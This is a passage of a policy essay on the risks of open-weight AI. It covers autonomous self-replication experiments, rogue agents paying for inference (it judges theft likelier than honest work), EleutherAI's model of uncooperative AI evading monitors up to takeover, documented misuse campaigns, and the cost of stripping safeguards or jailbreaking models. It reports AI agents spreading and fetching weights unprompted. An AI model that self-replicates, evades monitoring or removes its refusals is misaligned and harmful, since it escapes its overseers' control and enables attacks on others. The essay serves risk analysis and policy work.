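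The copies could also copy themselves. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had the expensive processor that the model needed and that most computers lack.

In some runs the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. That behavior weakens the essay's distinction between copying an agent and copying a model, since an agent that runs on a public model can copy just a few text files to a new machine and download the weights there.

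In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) described a similar agent, running on an open model that fits on one processor, in an isolated network of varied machines. Individual break-in attempts often failed, but the worm kept spreading because surviving copies could retry a difficult target until they succeeded. Repeated attempts have the same effect in the illustrative calculation at the start, which uses attackers instead of copies of an agent.

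By October the commenter's forecast looked roughly right about capability. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported for Anthropic that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the experimenters had removed some security steps. These tests differ from Palisade's, so they do not show that GLM-5.2 equals Opus 4.6 in general.

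Zhou and Freeman are more concerned about small models, which could run on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters ran inference on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect such models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The copies might spread slowly, doubling in number every few days. Even at one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two, unless something stopped the spread or the copies ran out of resources.

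As these abilities have grown, companies have given them less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but has since removed it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

### Paying for inference

An agent that rents its model can run only while somebody pays for it. It might start on a free hosting plan or use a credit card its owner left accessible, but eventually it needs an income. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions agents that have tried prediction markets, gig work, job applications and launching their own cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts fail. Some seem to succeed, but one of the products on sale is a guide to making money with OpenClaw, so the author finds it hard to separate results from hype.

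Agents may do better by having many poor offspring than a few rich ones. The commenter who wrote about antibiotic resistance imagined a parent with enough money for 500 million tokens of inference. It could give all the money to one copy, or give a hundred copies enough for 5 million tokens each. Today's agents are bad at holding on to money, and a thief who tricks one of the hundred copies gets only that copy's share, so the second plan is safer for the lineage.

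Setting up a business takes much longer than copying a file, and agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested a simple rule for this, which Gus Hamilton later revised. It gives the chance of success as

P = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

where t is the time the task would take a person and T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The exponent κ describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. At κ = 1, Ord's original version, the risk stays constant. Hamilton's estimates for the best models run from about 0.6 to 0.9, which means that an agent that gets through the early stages becomes somewhat less likely to fail.

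Suppose that building a business that covers an agent's bills would take a person 160 hours, and that κ is 0.7.

| Task length at which the agent succeeds half the time | Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.8% | 8% |
| 20 hours | 5% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 16% | 83% |
| 80 hours | 32% | 98% |

Price matters much less than reliability here. Halving the price of inference lets whoever pays for the agent make two attempts instead of one, which raises the chance in the first row from 0.8% to 1.6%. Doubling the length of task the agent can handle raises it to 5%. On these figures, an ordinary price change would hardly affect when self-supporting agents become likely. A very large fall would, because a hundred attempts at 0.8% each give a 55% chance of at least one success, provided nobody notices the failures and steps in.

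A rise in the price of inference may leave established agents in business, even if the same price would have discouraged anyone from starting them in the first place. For example, an agent might take jobs worth $300 and spend $20 on inference for each attempt. If half its attempts succeed, each paid job costs it $40. If inference becomes five times as expensive, that cost rises to $200, and the agent still makes a profit.

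The $300 is the weak point in this example, because any company can run the same model openly, without hiding from hosts and banks. Competition among such companies should push the price of the work down towards the cost of inference, leaving a rogue agent little margin to absorb a rise in compute prices. Theft avoids this problem, and an agent running on hijacked machines has no compute bill. A rogue agent therefore seems more likely to support itself through crime than through honest work.

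### EleutherAI's model of governability

The same contest between copying and removal could take place inside AI companies. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a mathematical model of it, mainly the work of David Johnston. The model tracks what share of the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI is "uncooperative" as AI takes over more of the work. Labour is uncooperative if a good enough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce successors that misbehave too. The model measures progress by the growth of AI labour rather than by time, so the share follows the same path whether AI takes over the work quickly or slowly.

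Once people do a negligible part of the work, the new uncooperative labour in each period is

(1 − c) × [k(1 − q) + rq]

Here q is the current uncooperative share, and c is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers catch and fix. Leakage, k, is the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and r is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself relative to cooperative labour. EleutherAI's central estimates are 0.062 for k and 1 for r, which means neither kind of labour has an advantage in reproducing itself.

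The fraction caught also depends on q. Cooperative systems improve monitoring, while uncooperative ones work on evading it, and EleutherAI assumes the uncooperative ones are twice as productive at evasion. Growing complexity also makes AI harder to monitor, even if no system tries to hide.

With these estimates, the uncooperative share settles near 25%, as a rough calculation shows. At that share, monitoring grows in proportion to the cooperative share, 0.75. The obstacles to monitoring grow by 1 for complexity plus 2 × 0.25 for evasion, or 1.5. Monitors therefore see 0.75 out of 2.25, or a third of the misbehaviour. Developers have fixed about 56% of what they see, so c is about 0.19. The formula then gives uncooperative output of 0.81 × (0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25), or about 0.24. Total output is about 0.96, because filters discard some work, so a quarter of the new labour is uncooperative and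 the share stays at 25%. At a share of 10%, the same calculation gives about 12%, so the share would still be rising.

EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk, and admits that this line is somewhat arbitrary. In its central case, the share crosses the line when AI does about ten times as much of the work as people, about 1.4 years after the two were equal. There is no single point in time after which control is lost, but small changes to the assumptions can lead to a very different result. Halving the leakage or tripling the effort on monitoring keeps the share below 10%, while fixing known problems more slowly than in the central case can lead to a complete takeover. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures.

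The most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI says this is untrue today but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the share would settle at about 1.5%. The value of r is also close to a guess. RepliBench is relevant to it because it tests autonomous copying, but misbehaviour can also spread in other ways, such as through training data.

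In the model, developers monitor their systems and fix what they find, so it does not describe people who run open-weight models on their own. Setting c to zero gives some idea of what happens without monitoring. With r at 1, the uncooperative share then rises to 100% if there is any leakage at all. This is partly an artefact, because the model includes nothing else that could limit the share, such as users abandoning a system that works badly.

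### Loss of control in open models

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay from early 2025, argues that anyone can run an open-weight model without taking any precautions. Researchers who study how to keep control of AI usually assume that whoever runs it is taking some. But in 2023, an anonymous developer was willing to tell an early agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, though it achieved nothing.

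The essay's author asked several researchers about this in August 2024, and they were fairly relaxed. Most argued that hosted models would stay ahead, so dangerous behaviour would appear first inside a large company, and the world would have time to stop the release of open models that could do the same. The author doubts nearly every step of this argument. A company might keep quiet about what it saw, and experts do not agree on what would count as a serious warning. Even after a clear warning, a single developer that kept releasing weights would undo everyone else's restraint. A ban would have to be global and quick, and it would probably require severe penalties and intrusive surveillance to keep people from sharing copies. The author does not call for such a ban and wants researchers to look for alternatives while there is time.

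A commenter added that a developer's tests before release can miss abilities that a later technique will bring out, after the weights are public. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nobody could cheaply turn it into a model that reasons at length before answering. By February 2025, fine-tuning on a thousand examples was enough to do so. The commenter concluded that policymakers should judge a release by the computing power used to train the model, because its abilities at release are a poor guide to what it will be able to do later.

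The main reply came from a commenter who works on controlling AI inside companies. They agreed that some developers will be careless, but argued that the world is still better off if others, preferably the more powerful ones, have models that are aligned or at least under control. Those models can defend against attacks from misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. This is a good reason to keep working on hosted models even if open ones escape control. It also fits the economics above, where a rogue agent has to compete with companies that run better models and don't need to hide.

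This helps more when defenders can act where the attack takes place. A well-aligned model can find a flaw in a cloud company's software, and the company can fix it the same day. The model is much less useful for protecting a cheap television box whose maker has stopped issuing updates and whose owner may never learn that it is running somebody else's agent.

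## Influence campaigns and break-ins, with and without a provider watching

The owner of a hijacked television box cannot see what an agent is doing on it. A company that hosts a model can inspect the requests its customers send. OpenAI and Anthropic have both caught people misusing their models this way, although their reports show that detection often comes late. When people run models themselves, no provider can inspect their requests.

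### Two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how both spread propaganda through seemingly independent people and organizations. The Russian group wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and these reports gave OpenAI much of its evidence.

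Some of them discussed pay, hiring and firing at a think tank called the Social Research Center, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The center's Latin American staff seem to have believed they were doing ordinary research. In another report, the operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and asked schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one school did so. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

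The Russian campaign had been active for at least several months. Fact-checkers were already debunking what appears to be one of its fakes in March 2026, and in May the Bolivian government had to deny a rumour that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact 5 out of 6, the highest of the 30 influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But OpenAI does not take the operators' claims at face value, because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, possibly to impress their boss.

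The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran war to small and midsize news sites. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the first article appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, so the campaign had lasted about 15 months when OpenAI announced the ban. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read or answered.

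OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it knew with the authorities. The ban probably didn't hinder the Russians much, since they had mainly lost help with paperwork. Public exposure may have hurt the campaigns more. The Middle East Monitor, which had run at least 21 of the Iranian articles, took down the fake authors' pages. But one invented journalist's posts on Daily Kos, an American site with an open community section, were still up when NPR published its story.

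A ban does not stop the same people from using another model. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, yet the Russian operators seemed to be working from there. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that returned a year after the company exposed it and also made videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes more generally that such actors may use different models at different stages of their work.

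### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Hackers have more to gain from a capable model than propagandists who want help writing memos. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also invented some of its results, so the hackers had to check them.

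Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when sustained activity triggered its detection systems. It has not said when the campaign began. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. By then the hackers had broken into a handful of their targets.

Banning an account does not remove a hacker from a network. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations, which might not need Claude. The warning therefore probably helped the organizations already compromised more than the ban did, because they could not end the break-in until they knew about it.

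The group could have continued with another model too. It mostly used standard open-source security programs, which its own software connected to Claude. An open-weight model would probably have done the job worse in 2025, but that disadvantage has shrunk since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that free software now provides much of what the group had to build.

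The same report describes what two attackers did before a provider stepped in. One criminal used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and a suspected Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The illustrative calculation at the start assumed that a provider bans each attacker after five attempts. At 20 attempts a day, an attacker would make 420 in three weeks, close to the 500 that the calculation allowed someone with a private copy and $500. Much of the safety advantage of a hosted model therefore depends on how fast its provider reacts.

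### Propaganda from models nobody monitors

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether someone could produce political messages in bulk without any provider. He used three open-weight models of 24 to 30 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, plus Google's Gemini Nano, which runs inside the Chrome browser. All four work on hardware a well-equipped individual might own.

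Olejnik wrote eight personas, ranging from far left to far right, each with its own style and tone (one was far right, aggressive and sarcastic). Every persona replied to 180 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In half of the runs, the model saw only the post. In the other half, it also saw the comment that had changed the poster's mind, and had to reply to that comment in character.

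Four models, each playing eight personas, replied to 180 posts in two kinds of run. They produced 11,520 replies without a single refusal, and nobody had to remove their safeguards first. The replies generally stayed in character, typically scoring a little above 4 out of 5, and the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. The far-left and far-right personas became more extreme when they had an opponent. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 percent of their replies counted as extreme when they answered the post alone, compared with 69 to 85 percent when they answered the winning comment.

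One of the four language models that wrote the replies also produced all of these scores. No human rated the replies. Olejnik's study shows that the text is cheap to produce, but he did not test whether it would persuade a real audience. He does cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a small open-weight model, after extra training, was at least as persuasive as GPT-4o in several settings.

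The lack of refusals also does not show that a large hosted model would have refused, because Olejnik did not give one the same task. Many chatbots will argue about politics in an assigned voice. The more important difference is that a provider could notice one customer answering the same post as eight different people, while nobody would notice this on a private machine.

More text may not help a campaign much. In 2024 LAist quoted Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, as saying that AI did not solve these operations' main problem, which was getting their material in front of people in a believable way. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, also found that campaigns relying on mass-produced, low-quality posts got minimal engagement. The Iranian campaign fits this pattern, since its comments got little attention while the articles that editors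 accepted found readers.

But AI helped with the articles too. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. A privately run model can also polish English, so an operator could probably get this help without a provider.

Russian and Iranian covert operators used ChatGPT, and OpenAI discovered them. Olejnik had thought such operators would avoid hosted models because of the risk of discovery. Perhaps these operators found ChatGPT more convenient, or did not expect anyone to read their memos. Other operators may now be more careful.

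### What monitoring is for

A provider that monitors its model can stop a user, warn others and give society evidence of how people misuse AI. Losing the provider weakens some of these functions more than others.

The most obvious loss is the ability to stop a user, because a customer banned by one host can rent the same open-weight model from another or run it privately. Someone else then has to interrupt the operation at a later stage, such as a social media platform that removes fake profiles or a company that removes an intruder from its network.

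People who see an attack arrive can still warn others, though usually later than a provider, which sometimes sees the attack being prepared. In a June 2025 case reported by OpenAI and relayed by the security site CISO2CISO, someone was using ChatGPT to develop malicious software. OpenAI alerted its partners, who got the software removed from the site distributing it, and the company thought it had caught the effort early. Without a provider, a warning may depend on the first victims. Microsoft, for instance, had already described one of the suspected Russian group's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account.

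The evidence that a provider's monitoring gives society is probably the hardest to replace, because a provider can see what people intended and who was behind a campaign. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, from which OpenAI learned of a much larger effort to suppress dissent. If the user had used a private model, outsiders would have had only the resulting posts as evidence.

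| Function | The developer hosts the model | Another company hosts it | The user runs it privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the user | Can ban, but the user may switch models | Can ban, but the same model is available elsewhere | Only where the operation reaches a platform or a target |
| Warning others | Sometimes before the harm | Sometimes, if the host monitors use | Usually after the attack reaches someone |
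| Evidence for society | Can include plans and drafts | Depends on what the host records and publishes | Mostly the visible results |

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that nobody can monitor or block dangerous use of an open model on hardware the user controls. This is true of exchanges with the model, but influence campaigns and break-ins, like self-copying agents, usually depend on other services too. A cloud company knows who rents its machines, even if it does not read what the machines process. A bank could notice unusual payments, such as wages for staff at a think tank with no obvious source of income. Sites that share models can see what people upload, but not what happens after a download.

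Outside investigators can also find a good deal. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes how researchers examined an Israeli company's digital infrastructure and identified a campaign that involved training government employees in Angola. But such investigations often cannot establish which model the operators used or how much it helped them. This makes marginal risk harder to judge for open-weight models, where people most want to know it.

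### What the published cases leave out

A provider can publish only the cases it detects. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught nine out of ten such accounts, it missed about 92, and if it caught one in ten, it missed about 7,500. The number of bans alone does not show how many accounts Anthropic missed, and it would rise if detection improved while misuse stayed the same.

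Companies also choose which cases to describe, apart from any the law requires them to report. Anthropic says that its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical. Careless operators may also be more likely to be caught. Linvill thought the Russians were caught partly because they took the shortcut of having ChatGPT write their memos. The published cases could therefore make the average misuse look more serious than it is, while missing the most careful operators entirely.

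Comparing independent lists of campaigns would give a rough idea of how many one observer misses, and ecologists use much the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose a provider finds 30 campaigns on its model, outside researchers find 20, and six appear on both lists. The provider then caught six of the researchers' 20, or 30 percent. If it caught the same share of all campaigns, there were about 100. The real number would probably be higher, because conspicuous campaigns are likely to appear on both lists.

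For privately run models, the provider's list is always empty, so this comparison is impossible. Platforms and researchers could compare their own lists of campaigns, but they would still have to work out which ones used a private model. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare, and no better evidence that a lot of it is going unseen.

### The privacy case against wider monitoring

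OpenAI exposed the Russians by reading what they had written for their superiors. A company that can do this can also read a journalist's notes or a dissident's plans, and a government may demand them. Some of the operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report were building systems to identify and monitor dissidents. People who live under such governments have good reason to prefer a model they can use without being monitored.

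Wider monitoring would also flag many innocent people, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a million people run open-weight models and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Somebody would have to investigate each one, presumably by reading the user's conversations.

Monitoring private use would mean looking inside private computers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects the owners of much more powerful AI to discover terrorists who use an open model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues in reply that this would require nearly worldwide surveillance of the people who use such models, which no country could impose alone and which would sacrifice many of the freedoms it was supposed to protect. The essay also describes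 open models as a valuable check on the power of the largest AI companies. It does not support regulating them today, although it describes the dangers as serious and the present defences as inadequate.

Olejnik proposes monitoring public conversations and the accounts that coordinate them instead of restricting access to models. His personas kept their views and style so steady across topics that their consistency might expose them. He did not build a detector to test this, and some people with strong opinions are just as consistent. Still, this kind of monitoring needs only what people have already posted. For break-ins, the closest equivalent is organizations monitoring their own networks, which can reveal an intruder regardless of the model used.

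## Models with their safeguards removed, and what they cost to make and run

Someone who wants to misuse AI without a provider seeing it needs a model that will not refuse, and thousands are free to download. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 6,500 of them in July 2026. Their labels included "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the refusals the developer trained into the model.

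The figure counts labels, so it misses altered models without one and probably includes many copies of the same model. Earlier counts used different methods, so comparing them with this figure does not show a trend. Casper estimated about 7,000 in 2025, while *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 among about 700,000 models by March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the 11,598 as breaching its content policy, and the flag just added a notice to the model's page.

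### What Hugging Face allows

According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face's policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that tries to generate malicious code. Whether this covers a model without refusals depends largely on the word "designed", because the model may write malicious code on request even though its creator may have wanted it for violent fiction or for testing the security of their own network.

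In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 by the same creator stayed up, though users had to accept a page of conditions to get it. The creator said this second version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker also found models by other people that were openly advertised for attacks, including one whose creators said they had tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others. If it removed the model because of its name, a creator could comply by choosing a blander name.

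These decisions will soon be up to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion. He said it hosts more than 3 million models, so the labelled ones are roughly one in 460. Huang promised to keep the site open to every model builder and did not mention altered models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, so it has little commercial reason to restrict downloads. However, a scandal could hurt it more than it would have hurt a small company.

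### Why removing a model achieves little

Other people copy altered models quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. More than a thousand accounts made the originals, but three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those three, which made 936 copies, is no longer on the site, and neither are its models. That leaves more than 7,000 copies from other accounts. Some models are also on Ollama, a service that lets a programmer install a model with a single command.

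A ban can even prompt people to copy the models it targets. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would remove models of real people, which users had been using to make pornography of them without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The short notice period Civitai had given the original uploaders also helped the people making copies.

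Existing copies also make new ones easier to justify. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) removed the refusals from ten models and published most of the results. Other people had already released altered versions of nine of the ten, so the paper argues that comparable models were available anyway. For the tenth, downloaders must log in and share their contact details, but the site approves everyone automatically. This argument from marginal risk is reasonable in each case, but it also means that the first release of an altered model makes every later one look harmless.

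Altered models have become much easier to make. In late 2025 a free tool called Heretic reduced the work to one command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Use had started growing faster before Heretic existed. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and their growth sped up in mid-2025 as Ollama, a tool for running models locally, matured. Difficulty of installation seems to have limited use more than the number of models did.

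10a Labs classed a quarter of these programs as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals turns a model into just "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research in 2024 helped make such tools possible, said he felt torn. The security expert Alan Woodward accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but saw that as different from giving the result to everybody.

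Weidmann's side can point to the lack of visible damage. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to that model by October 6, more than a month after its release. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of what was then Meta's best open-weight chatbot for less than $200, as described in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Their online summary, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reports that the original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused three. The altered model scored 63% on a test of general knowledge, against 62% for the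 original, so the change did not measurably reduce its general knowledge.

A year later, removing a model's safeguards cost almost nothing. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and those of the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for under $0.50. The smaller model took half an hour on the free tier of Google Colab. The result fits in a file of less than 100 MB that other people can add to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to do the work. Most of the saving came from better methods, since the same job had taken hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

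Removing the safeguards from larger models still costs more. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Scaling the Llama 3 figure by size alone gives about $27, so much of the difference may come from repeated trials and renting machines big enough to hold the model. Few users have to pay the $1,200 themselves. The developer, Z.ai (Zhipu in China), published the weights on August 28, 2026. Eleven days later, famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reported that a company was selling access to an altered version running on its own machines.

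Attackers can sometimes get past a model's refusals with a cleverly worded request, without changing its weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four hosted models and got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but could not do the same with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A badly protected hosted model can therefore be cheaper to misuse than a large open one, at least until its provider notices and fixes the weakness.

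The most systematic evidence comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials for each combination. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model could be made to score above 0.74, including five that other researchers had trained to resist alteration.

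Hossain and colleagues counted a trial only if the model's score on a general test fell by no more than a tenth, so the altered models could still lose some ability. Without this limit, they could make Qwen3-8B look very harmful while its test score fell from 59% to 18%, but a model that damaged would agree to almost anything and be little use to anybody. The 21 models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Brief trials on two larger ones gave similar results, and 64 examples were enough to bring Llama 3 70B to 0.93. None of these was among the strongest open models of 2026, so the study does not show that people can alter all current open-weight models, although the evidence on GLM-5.3 is consistent with these results.

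Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Two of them cut Llama models' scores on the general test from around 40% to below 10% without preventing most of the harmful answers. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack that used only a little harmful data. One cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could still be useful against accidents, since even fine-tuning on harmless data tends to weaken a model's refusals.

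### Why adding skill costs more

Removing a model's refusals can take only a very slight change because it adds no knowledge. Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals can control whether it refuses. A few dozen training examples can be enough to remove refusals because they all teach the model to comply, and a model that learns to comply with requests about one forbidden subject will often comply with requests about others. New skills carry over less well, and knowing how to exploit one kind of software flaw may help little with another.

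Developers usually build such skills through practice. The model attempts many tasks, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This takes far more computing than removing refusals. Suppose that removing refusals takes ten passes through 64 examples of 500 tokens each, or 320,000 tokens in total. A modest practice programme might have 5,000 tasks, with 20 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt, which comes to 5 billion tokens, more than 15,000 times as many. Someone also has to write the tasks and find a way to check the answers, which is especially hard when the check requires a laboratory.

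GLM-5.3 is an example of how much further training can improve a model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. On one test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to the company's own figures in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But Z.ai is a large AI company with staff and hardware that few attackers could match. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could, the model was still weaker than the company's hosted model o3.

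Most attackers therefore have little reason to pay to make a model more capable. Once a company like Z.ai has paid for that and published the weights, anyone else can have the same capability for the cost of removing the refusals, or for free if they download a copy that someone has already altered. Waiting for the next release is usually cheaper than improving an existing model.

### Renting a machine or paying by the token

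Running the model also costs money. KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, so the figure must be for a heavily compressed version, which is likely to perform somewhat worse. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the weights would take up about 1,500 GB.

Three data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each could barely hold the compressed version. The prices in *Badllama 3* imply that one processor rented for up to about $3.30 an hour in 2024. At that rate, three would cost about $10 an hour, or $240 a day.

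Paying a host by the token is simpler for occasional use. Any company with suitable machines can host an open-weight model, subject to its licence, so hosts have to compete on price. Only the developer and its partners can sell access to a closed model such as Claude, so they can charge more. 10a Labs lists one uncensored model at $0.20 per million tokens of input, which is the length of several novels.

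For difficult work, the cost of a completed job is more informative than the price per token, because a weaker model may need many more tokens to finish. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3...* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Most attempts fail, however. The full GLM-5.3 succeeded in about one attempt in eight in a test with known browser flaws. If each attempt cost $20.40 and one in eight worked, a success would cost about $163 on average.

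The next table shows how many attempts an attacker could buy with $2,000 at $20.40 each. For the last row, we assume that a stronger hosted model costs five times as much to run.

| Route | Cost of getting past the safeguards | Attempts with the remaining money | Attempts if running the model cost half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove GLM-5.3's safeguards oneself | $1,200 | 39 | 78 |
| Use a copy that someone else has altered | $0 | 98 | 196 |
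| Break a weakly protected hosted model | $300 | 83 | 166 |
| The same, at five times the running cost | $300 | 16 | 33 |

These figures are rough. The $1,200 is for the full GLM-5.3 and the $20.40 for the lighter version, while the $300 is an upper limit from tests of other models. The two hosted rows are optimistic for the attacker, since the provider may close the account long before the money runs out. Even so, with an altered copy from somebody else, the same money buys more than twice as many attempts. That is a slightly bigger gain than someone who alters the model themselves would get from halving the running cost.

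Renting three processors to run the model privately costs about as much per day as twelve of these attempts, so someone who uses it only occasionally would save money by paying a host, though the host may monitor them. A private copy makes more sense for an attacker who uses the model heavily or is very worried about being seen.

### Who sets the price

The companies that influence the price of running a model don't set their prices with misuse in mind. Chipmakers set the price of processors, cloud companies add the cost of power and buildings, and model hosts compete for customers. Developers also lower the price whenever they publish a smaller model that can do the same job. A government could raise prices with a tax, but defenders would pay more too. Doubling the running cost would cut the 98 attempts in the table to 49, but it would also double the bill of every company that uses AI to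 look for flaws in its own software.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026). Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them. Across all chips sold so far, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though Epoch expects the growth to slow (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, 2026).

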